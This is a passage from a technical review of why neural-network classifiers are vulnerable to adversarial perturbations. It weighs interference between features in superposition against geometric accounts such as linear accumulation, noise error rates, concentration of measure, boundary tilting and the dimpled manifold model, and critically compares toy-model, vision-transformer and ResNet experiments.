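Proposition 1 in the paper gives the best attack for a linear version of the network, one that only adds up weighted inputs. Let $s$ be the class the network currently chooses and $t$ the class the attacker wants. The network computes their scores by taking the dot product of the activations with the readout directions $w_s$ and $w_t$. The matrix $W_e$ contains the directions $v_i$ of all the inputs as its columns, so a perturbation $\delta$ of the input changes the activations by $W_e\delta$. The gap between the two scores then changes by

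$$\Delta(z_t - z_s) = (w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta = g^\top \delta, \qquad \text{where } g = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. If the budget limits the length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$, then

$$g^\top \delta \;\le\; \|g\|\,\|\delta\| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|g\|.$$

Both sides are equal only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$ and uses the whole budget. The best attack is therefore

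$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},$$

and it changes input $i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$. An input that overlaps more with the target than with the current class goes up, and one that overlaps less goes down. If it overlaps equally with both, it stays the same. (Under the maximum norm, every input with an unequal overlap would instead move by the full allowance, up or down.)

In the example with three categories, $g = (-1, 1, 0.2)$, so the best attack mostly lowers the evidence for hate speech and raises the evidence for political argument, with a little sport added. It reverses the decision with a perturbation of length 0.035, compared with 0.25 for sport alone. Proposition 1 gives the fastest way to change the classifier's answer, but in this example the attack only narrowly produces an error. The evidence for hate speech and political argument is almost level after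 the attack, at 0.4755 and 0.4745, and a slightly larger change would make political argument the correct answer.

Interference contributes more when there are many categories. Suppose there were 50 categories like sport, each with the same small difference in overlap. Together they would move the scores as much as hate speech and political argument do, and the classifier would change its answer when the real gap was only half closed. Such an attack could look arbitrary because it would make dozens of small changes to apparently irrelevant inputs, but the directions would determine each change.

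Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted attacks with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a white-box method that repeatedly takes small steps to increase the error while staying within the budget. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each configuration, they trained five networks and attacked each 1,000 times. The average similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random perturbations averaged 0. Adding a step that sets negative outputs to zero did not change the values for the two larger configurations.

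Attacks that use only the network's outputs, without access to its weights, also found perturbations that partly followed the predicted pattern. These attacks are closer to what someone testing a moderation service from outside could do. SPSA estimates the gradient from small trial changes, and its perturbations had a similarity to the prediction of 0.86 with 30 classes and 0.79 with 90. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, and its perturbations reached 0.55 with 90 classes.

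An independent team repeated the toy experiments and published its results in August 2026. The attacks it found were even closer to the predicted attack, with similarities that rounded to 1.00 in all three configurations. The team attributes the difference to continuing each search until it found the best perturbation it could, whereas the original searches stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. It also added a stricter comparison, using only random perturbations that fooled the network. Their similarities to the predicted attack were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21, from the smallest configuration to the largest. Any perturbation that works has to point partly in the right direction, so the original baseline of 0 made the contrast look larger than it was.

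These high similarities alone do not show that interference makes the network vulnerable. In a linear network, $g$ is the direction in which the gap between the two scores changes fastest, whether or not the features overlap, so a competent search will find it. The independent team confirmed this in networks with a dimension for every class, where the attacks still matched the prediction but failed to fool the network. To show that interference is the cause, researchers have to vary the amount of overlap and count how many attacks succeed.

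### Removing the compression

Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as there were classes. It then learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack budget they tried. They also varied the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.2, from the original paper and the independent replication.

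| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The main result holds up, since robust accuracy falls with each added class per dimension in all four columns. The size of the fall depends on the training and the attack. The replication team trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and thinks this explains why they were more robust with two dimensions. With five dimensions, most of its figures are lower, which the team attributes to a stronger attack with larger steps and five random starting points. The original paper also describes random restarts, but its released code did not include them. When the team ran that code as published, robust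 accuracy with five dimensions rose from 95.0 to 97.0 percent as classes per dimension went from one to two, so a weak attack can hide the effect when there are few classes per dimension.

The original paper also concludes that a larger layer is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. However, the first row of its own results is an exception, and in the replication the larger layer does worse than the smaller one at two classes per dimension and about as well at three. It is therefore uncertain whether size alone improves robustness.

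Two of the paper's own results also conflict. With one class per dimension, it reports no successful attacks in 1,000, but its appendix gives robust accuracies of 98.7 and 92.0 percent, which imply that 1.3 and 8 percent of inputs were misclassified. The replication quotes those figures correctly. The conflict may arise because the two measures are defined differently. An attack counts as successful only if the input's correct class stays the same, whereas robust accuracy may also count as errors the cases where the attack changed the correct class and the network correctly gave the new one.

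However, that would probably have produced many more errors. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can lower one total and raise another by 0.14 each, which closes any gap smaller than 0.28. Nonzero inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so gaps that small should be common, and counting them would push robust accuracy well below 98.7 percent. Imperfect training may be a better explanation. A network whose directions are slightly uneven will make a few real errors even with enough dimensions, and the replication's networks that were trained for longer did better in this row. The paper does not discuss the conflict, so the cause is uncertain. The finding of no successful attacks is safest to apply to networks that have learned perpendicular directions, since having enough dimensions may not guarantee this.

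Two further results connect the failures to particular overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues trained a network in which one class had to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks on the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged, as Proposition 1 predicts. The independent team attacked every ordered pair of classes and found that attacks succeeded more often on pairs with stronger interference. A general loss of capacity might make a small network fragile, but would not obviously explain why an attacker could confuse some pairs of classes more easily than others.

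Compression alone also doesn't determine how features are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks that each fit three classes into the same two dimensions. In one, the third class overlaps equally with the first two, so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged. In the other, the third class points towards class 1 and away from class 2, so the same attack changes that input strongly. Which arrangement a network learns depends partly on which features occur together in its training data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that networks keep such features apart to limit interference, and they use this to explain attack transfer. In the replication, networks with ample space did keep these features nearly perpendicular, but networks with too little space merged them into a single direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen similar merging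 in their networks.

### Sufficient but not necessary

In the argmax task, every input is real evidence for its class, so the data contain no misleading patterns for the network to learn. An attack counts only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Networks with perpendicular directions resisted attack, and vulnerability rose as the researchers added classes to the same space. Uneven interference is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, even without fragile patterns in the training data.

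A network can be vulnerable without interference between its features. Stevinson and colleagues themselves provide an example, a network they trained to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. The network learned to represent each number by sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, in perpendicular directions, and it answered every problem correctly. It received each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number's position. By changing the entries of one list slightly, the researchers could distort the waves and make the answer wrong.

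The researchers understood the method well enough to build such an attack by hand, using waves at the network's frequencies. In one test, this attack succeeded with a perturbation of length 0.22, compared with 0.17 for a gradient search and 0.97 for changing a single entry. Training the network to resist small perturbations raised its accuracy against perturbations up to a fixed size from 0 to 85 percent, but larger ones still defeated it in the same way. The network was vulnerable because its calculation depended on exact values, and adding more dimensions would not have removed this weakness.

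In both kinds of toy model, the attacker can also adjust each input number separately. Someone who respells a word in a post changes many features at once, and because the new spelling determines how they change, may be unable to produce the most damaging combination. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that more constrained attacks may not be able to exploit interference at all.

A successful evasion is therefore weak evidence of interference. AutoMod would also miss altered fragments if it simply relied on recognising certain words. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to take measurements inside a trained network, where nobody has a complete list of the features. They have begun making such measurements, mostly on image classifiers.

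## Whether interference explains attacks on trained image classifiers

Three research teams have looked for effects of interference in trained image classifiers. One varied how much the classes overlap in the final layer and examined the attacks that worked. The other two compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They used different indirect measures of superposition, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

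### Overlapping classes in vision transformers

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a later version of their toy-model study, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) extended the work to vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They trained these networks on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes such as truck, car and horse.

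The researchers inserted a bottleneck layer with only 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the output. As in the toy networks, the score of each class $c$ is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, and the researchers could get the readout directions $w_c$ directly from the weights. The ten directions must overlap heavily in two dimensions but can be nearly perpendicular in ten.

Suppose an attack makes the network label a truck (the source class, $s$) as a car (the target class, $t$). If it moves the activations straight along $w_t - w_s$, the score of every other class changes in proportion to its overlap with that direction. The latent-space profile lists these predicted changes:

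$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

The input-space profile estimates what the actual perturbation $\delta$ does to each score. It uses the gradient $g_c = \partial z_c / \partial x$, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the score of class $c$ fastest:

$$a_c = g_c \cdot \delta.$$

For each successful attack, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists across the eight classes other than the source and target. An attack that turns a truck into a car has to raise the car score relative to the truck score, and $r$ is positive for the target and negative for the source by construction. Including those two classes would therefore have produced a high correlation even if overlap played no part. In the truck example, the perturbation also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps.

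The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of class directions. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Corrupted images have ordinary damage such as blur or noise.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Overlap | Profile correlation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
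|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

The correlation falls steadily as the overlap shrinks. The two-dimensional network is also much less accurate, which could have distorted the comparison, but the same trend appeared in ResNet-50, a different kind of image network. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 94 and 97 percent while the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

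The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a narrow bottleneck would produce a high value anyway. By the chain rule, $a_c = w_c \cdot J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix that converts small pixel changes into changes in the bottleneck. Each profile is therefore a set of dot products between the class directions $w_c$ and a single vector, which is $J\delta$ for $a_c$ and $w_t - w_s$ for $r_c$. In two dimensions, there are few ways for these vectors to differ. If the ten class directions were spread evenly around a circle, and the attack moved the activations in a random direction that favoured the target over the source, the correlation would average about 0.6. With ten perpendicular directions, $r_c$ would be zero for every bystander class, so the correlation would be undefined.

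The profiles show that attacks spill over onto other classes roughly as the overlaps predict. Finding out whether the overlap makes the network easier to attack requires measuring its accuracy under attack.

### Less overlap without more robustness

Overlap fell to a fifth of its original value from the narrowest bottleneck to the widest, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Most of that rise probably came from the wider network's higher accuracy on unaltered images. If the attack corrected no mistakes, it caused errors on about 80 percent of the images that the narrowest network had classified correctly, and about 85 percent for the widest. In the toy models, by contrast, networks with one dimension per class withstood nearly all attacks.

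Interference between class directions in the final layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of vulnerability in the wide networks. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just a general weakness of networks with little capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rises with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stays low. That is reasonable, but if overlap in the final layer explained the vulnerability, robustness should also improve when the overlap shrinks, and the figures show almost no improvement.

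An attack strong enough to defeat nearly every network can hide differences between them, and a weaker one might show that the wide networks are somewhat harder to fool. The bottleneck also controls only the last layer, and the twelve layers before it may contain many overlapping features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, describes how overlap also creates spurious connections between layers and mentions a hypothesis that these connections help cause adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that extending their analysis to the earlier layers would require methods for finding features without known labels.

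They also tested networks without a bottleneck, using weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. As they increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the profile correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that ordinary training settings can crowd classes together even in a layer with 384 dimensions. They also warn that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities, but they give no robust accuracy for these networks. In the bottleneck experiment, the correlation changed greatly while robustness hardly changed, so a higher correlation here is weak evidence of greater vulnerability.

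In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious. They point out that the image experiments measure correlations with overlap in the final layer and do not test the formula for the best attack on features recovered from earlier layers.

### Reconstruction loss in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis instead asked whether making a real network more robust reduces its superposition. They used versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One version was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially against progressively larger perturbations.

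To estimate superposition, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of directions $d_i$, eight times as many as the layer had dimensions, and tried to reconstruct the activations from a few of them:

$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The numbers $z_i$ measure how strongly each dictionary feature is active. In the main comparison, the autoencoder could use only 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, and at each limit it reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

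Gorton and Lewis treat the lower error as a sign of less superposition, for three reasons. A layer with more superposition has more features for the autoencoder to learn. More of those features are also active on any one image, so a fixed limit on active features leaves more out. When feature directions crowd together, the autoencoder has trouble telling a weakly active feature from interference, so it either reports some false activations or misses some real ones. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

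Robust networks may confine their activations to fewer dimensions. Suppose a layer squeezed 100 features into 8 dimensions. Superposition would be severe, but an autoencoder with 8 active features could still reconstruct every activation perfectly, because any point in an 8-dimensional space is a combination of 8 directions. Reconstruction error can therefore fall while superposition increases. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences between networks in average and scale, but not in the number of dimensions they use. Measuring that number in both kinds of network would be a simple check. Robust networks may also discard fine detail that ordinary networks record, which would leave the autoencoder less to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues likewise say that untested confounds weaken the connection between reconstruction error and how many features a network has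 or how much they interfere.

In a second experiment, Gorton and Lewis counted active dictionary features on 100,000 images before and after an attack. If attacks exploit interference, they should activate extra features, especially in later layers. Projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351 at the network's last stage, but only from 73 to 101 at the stage before. A simpler, single-step attack raised the last-stage average only from 126 to 128.

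The jump to 351 fits the interference account, but attacked images might also activate more dictionary features because they differ from the images the autoencoder learned from. Autoencoders do seem to preserve most of what makes the attacks work. In an exploratory test on another vision model, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The attacked images had all fooled the model before the replacement, and it still misclassified between 89 and 99 percent of them afterward, depending on the layer.

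Even if reconstruction error measured superposition perfectly, the ResNet18 comparison would show only that adversarial training reduces superposition, not that the reduction makes the network robust. Adversarial training could reduce superposition and increase robustness separately. To test whether one causes the other, researchers would have to change superposition directly and then attack the network, and Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do that in a real model. The bottleneck in the vision transformers changes superposition directly in one layer, and robustness hardly changed in that experiment.

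### Counting effective features

The researchers behind *Superposition as Lossy Compression* also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how the network divides its activity among the dictionary features. Let $p_i$ be feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

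If four features each have a share of 0.25, $F$ is 4. If one has 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, $F$ is about 2.6, because the three minor features add little. Superposition begins where $F$ exceeds the number of neurons in the layer. The team checked the method on 100 toy models whose feature counts were already known from the weights. The counts from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the known counts.

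They then adversarially trained networks of several designs and sizes on tasks ranging from telling apart two kinds of handwritten digits or clothing to recognising all ten classes in CIFAR-10. If robustness always requires less superposition, the count should have fallen in every case.

| Networks | Change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two-class tasks | Rose, up to twofold |
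| Three-class tasks | Often rose under mild training and fell under stronger training |
| Ten-class tasks | Fell by up to 60 percent, mostly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fell at every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | Rose, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, full width | Fell by up to half in early layers, rose up to fourfold in deep ones |

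The first three rows show the usual pattern for networks of standard size, and the next two show how width can override it. Both fit the paper's explanation that the effect depends on how much spare capacity the task leaves. Narrowing ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width removed the increase in the deep layers, as this explanation predicts. The results also shifted towards fewer features with clothing, which is harder to classify than digits.

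Some results don't fit. Networks of one type occasionally had fewer features with two classes than with three. The researchers could not explain why moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the number of features and stronger training then reduced it below its starting point. They also compared networks by the strength of their adversarial training rather than by their measured robust accuracy, so the results link more features to stronger training but don't show how much robustness each network gained.

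The autoencoders could also have introduced errors. They all used the same penalty for activating features, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* warns that the feature count is sensitive to this penalty. If adversarial training makes a layer's activations larger, the same penalty becomes relatively weaker, and more dictionary features may become active even though the network represents nothing new. Gorton and Lewis limited this problem by standardising the activations before training their autoencoders, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes no such step. Different amounts of feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one real feature into several, could also shift the count. The paper recommends using the count for comparisons, not as a literal number of features.

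### Amount or arrangement

If the counts are even roughly right, a network can become robust without reducing superposition. Attacks could still exploit whatever interference is present, because the amount of overlap and its arrangement can change separately.

In the earlier example with hate speech, political argument and sport, the average size of the overlap is almost the same in both versions of the classifier, at 0.47 in the uneven one and 0.50 in the even one, but adding sporting content changed the answer only in the uneven version. The effective number of features could not distinguish the two, because it depends only on how active the features are, not on their directions. Adversarial training could therefore add features and still make a network harder to attack, if it also moved the harmful overlaps away from the decisions that matter.

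Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others, which would explain why their adversarially trained toy networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. This is probably the best reply to the evidence of rising counts, but little direct evidence supports it. When they drew the overlaps between features in their toy networks as graphs, the graphs of robust and ordinary networks were strikingly similar, and the clearest difference was that the robust networks had less superposition. Nobody in these studies compared the arrangement of features in robust and ordinary image classifiers.

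Supporters of the capacity explanation can reply that it accounts for both sets of results. ImageNet's thousand classes probably strain ResNet18's capacity, so the explanation predicts the reduction that Gorton and Lewis inferred there, as well as the increases on easy tasks. The claim that robustness always requires less superposition accounts only for the reduction. Supporters of the interference account could reconcile it with almost any feature count by appealing to how the features are arranged, unless they say in advance which arrangements should be safe. However, the capacity explanation describes when the number of features rises or falls, not what an attack exploits.

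Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but they leave open how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally. The vision-transformer results support a somewhat stronger conclusion about one layer. Attacks in that layer follow the overlap between classes when it is large. But networks with little overlap are about as easy to fool, so the attacks must be able to exploit something else.

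Existing autoencoders could help test the arrangement reply, since their dictionaries contain directions as well as activations. Researchers could check whether adversarial training shrinks the overlaps between features that favour competing classes, even when the total count rises. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes training one autoencoder on both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network, which would make it easier to tell whether robust networks keep their old features and add variants, or replace them. It also proposes limiting superposition through the network's design and then measuring robustness. That experiment would need to cover earlier layers too and use several attack budgets to avoid the uncertainty left by the bottleneck results.

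## How geometry makes small changes sufficient

Interference can explain which directions in a network are sensitive, but not why a small change is enough even when the class directions hardly overlap. Geometric explanations start from the fact that an image has thousands of pixel values, so a change can be tiny in each one and still cross a decision boundary. There are several arguments for this, and they rest on different premises.

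### Small changes that add up

The simplest argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear score $z = w \cdot x + b$ with $n$ inputs, and let an attacker change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The most damaging change moves each input up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions push the score the same way. If $m$ is the average size of a weight, the score moves by

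$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

Suppose a linear classifier has $n$ inputs, each with a weight of size $m$. An attacker who changes every input by $\epsilon$, choosing each sign to push the score in the same direction, moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the score moves by 0.1. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.003. Choosing the signs therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, which is about 32 times here and 388 times for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values. The sum resembles the one for interference, but here the small contributions come directly from the inputs, so no features have to overlap.

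Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent when every pixel could change by a quarter of its range. A change of that size is visible but leaves the digits readable. They also trained deeper networks on images with random noise, but these misclassified 86 to 90 percent of attacked images, about as many as a network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9 percent. Random noise almost never contains the harmful combination of signs, so networks trained on noise learn little about that combination.

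How much an attacker gains also depends on how far the score has to move. If $t$ is the value of $z$ at the threshold, the change needed per input is

$$\epsilon = \frac{|z - t|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The hateful post that scored 0.83 needed a drop of about 0.2 in $z$ to fall below the threshold of 0.80. With 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.01, that takes a change of 0.02 per input. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar condition for small adversarial changes to exist, which is that the score is small compared with the size of the weights.

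Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that adding inputs usually makes the score larger too, so the ratio need not change. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. To make a linear classifier fail on 99 percent of the images, an attack needed a perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

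The objection is correct for enlarged pictures, because the new pixels repeat what their neighbours already show, and the evidence grows in step with the weights. Extra inputs help an attacker when the classifier puts weight on many inputs that carry little evidence. Tanay and Griffin also built images of 10,000 pixels, with noise in the left half and either black or white in the right. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and its output could be changed only by visibly repainting the right half. High dimension and a linear score therefore do not by themselves make a classifier vulnerable to small changes.

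*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks are less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random one, which contradicts the premise that a network is linear around each image. Small contributions can still add up in a nonlinear function if most of them keep their sign as the input changes, but $\epsilon m n$ no longer predicts how far the score moves.

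### Errors in a small share of the space

Another argument starts from how a classifier handles random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value and record the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the decision boundary near the original image is flat, its distance from the image is

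$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 percent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away.

The number of dimensions, $n$, does not appear in this formula, but it affects the length of the noise, which is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or about 39 for an image with 150,528 pixel values. A classifier can thus label an image correctly after 99 out of 100 random changes of length 39, yet mislabel it after a change about 170 times smaller, of length 0.23, straight toward the boundary. Almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does not affect the label. The part that points straight at the boundary is typically 0.1 long, however many dimensions there are.

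Trained networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the line the formula predicts. In one example, a network labelled 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, but a search found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, so an estimate based on one label's noise errors can badly overstate how safe the image is.

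If errors lie behind a nearly flat boundary, they fill large regions rather than rare, isolated pockets. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports measurements that support this. Across several datasets and network designs, boundaries were close to natural inputs throughout large subspaces.

The formula also shows why progress is hard. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate in the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and adversarial training each reduced the error rate in noise and increased the distance to the boundary. Noise training reduced the error rate more, while adversarial training increased the distance more, so the two quantities don't always improve at the same rate.

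Changing the shape of the boundary would not remove the problem. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever shape the error region has. The distance to an error is greatest when the boundary is flat. The inequality does not cover the original image at the center of the copies, which could in principle have no errors nearby.

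### What the theorems assume about the data

Related theorems apply to the data directly, without noise. They use concentration of measure, the fact that in high dimensions almost all of a space can lie close to any region of moderate size. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly the whole surface lies near the equator, wherever the pole is placed. A region around the pole that covers 1 percent of the surface extends almost to the equator, so it is close to nearly every point.

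In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers searched along the inner sphere from random points, they found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no misclassified points this way.

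*Adversarial Spheres* then proves that for any model that misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 percent gives a limit of about 0.10. The limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors. A simpler network that happened to suit the task made none when it had unlimited training data. With only a million training points, it learned most of its 500 coefficients incorrectly. These mistakes cancelled on random points, so the network made no errors in testing, but an attacker could choose points where they did not cancel.

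The other theorems make different assumptions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also places the data on a sphere and proves a limit that holds for every shape of boundary. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates the inputs from random numbers. The limits in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) apply even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) assumes that the network's weights are random. It proves that a network can be vulnerable before training, but does not establish how vulnerable it is after training.

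Real data probably don't meet the assumptions about spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1 percent of handwritten digits, yet its average distance from a digit was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance was only 1.3. Handwriting varies mostly along a few directions, so errors could in principle all lie at the far end of one of them. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limit on robustness for digits and CIFAR-10 and found that in most settings even the best adversarially trained models fell far short of it.

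*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all of at least one class's inputs lie in a very small part of the input space. Natural images plausibly meet this condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere results likely do not explain adversarial examples in practice by themselves. Concentration explains how an accurate classifier can have errors near almost every input, but the measured gaps mean that trained networks have errors much closer to their inputs than the data require.

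### Boundaries that run close to the data

If the data don't force errors to be so close, training must put the decision boundary there. Natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. An off-manifold change leads away from this surface, towards images that no camera would produce. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) stress that there are many such directions when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training examples constrain how the network classifies images on the manifold, but hardly constrain it elsewhere.

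Tanay and Griffin describe one way the boundary can come close to the examples, which they call boundary tilting. In a simplified picture, all the training examples lie on a table, with one class on the left, the other on the right and an upright wall between them as the boundary. Tilting the wall about the line where it meets the table changes no labels on the table, but it brings the wall nearer to the examples. A point 1 unit from the upright wall is only 0.16 units from a wall tilted by 81 degrees. In their calculation, the examples also vary in height, with a millionth of the variance they have across the table. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the labels of only 0.2 percent of examples.

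A learning algorithm may tilt the boundary because small differences in height happen to separate a few difficult training examples. Because this is overfitting, Tanay and Griffin expected regularisation, which penalises large weights, to reduce the tilt, and it did in their experiments with linear classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues' warning about weight decay suggests the opposite for deep networks, but the evidence is weak. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

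Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that a deep network's decision boundary runs alongside the whole manifold. In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to the manifold, then forms shallow dimples in it so that each example ends up on the correct side. These dimples are easier to form than a boundary that cuts cleanly between the classes, but they leave every image a short distance from the boundary, in a direction roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Adversarial training would only make the dimples deeper.

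The tilting account predicts that the damaging changes follow directions in which the data hardly vary. The dimpled account predicts that they leave the manifold almost at a right angle, look like noise, and are much smaller than any damaging change that stays on it. Shamir and colleagues tested the dimpled account by approximating the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes, and on small images those changes made sense to a viewer, such as giving a plane a bird's wings. Attacks that had to leave the manifold needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) likewise found that the natural image closest to an attacked one was almost always the original.

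This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a boundary with no special relation to the manifold would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the manifold has $k$ dimensions in a space of $n$, and the boundary is randomly oriented. An attack restricted to the manifold would then need a change $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as an unrestricted attack would. If $k$ is a fiftieth of $n$, the change would be about 7 times as long, while an attack restricted to the other directions would need a change only 1 percent longer. Experiments favour dimples over a randomly oriented boundary only if they show a larger gap than this.

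Shamir and colleagues also tracked the decision boundary during training on CIFAR-10. Its distance from the test images fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling, as the account predicts, but it was already small before training began. Errors can also lie on the manifold. In the experiment with two spheres, the search found errors without leaving the inner sphere. That manifold had 499 of the 500 dimensions, which left only one dimension off it, so the off-manifold accounts may not apply to such data.

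### Why people don't make the same errors

High dimension and occasional errors don't seem to be enough to cause adversarial examples. People see the same high-dimensional images and sometimes misjudge them, but invisible noise doesn't make them mistake a panda for a poodle.

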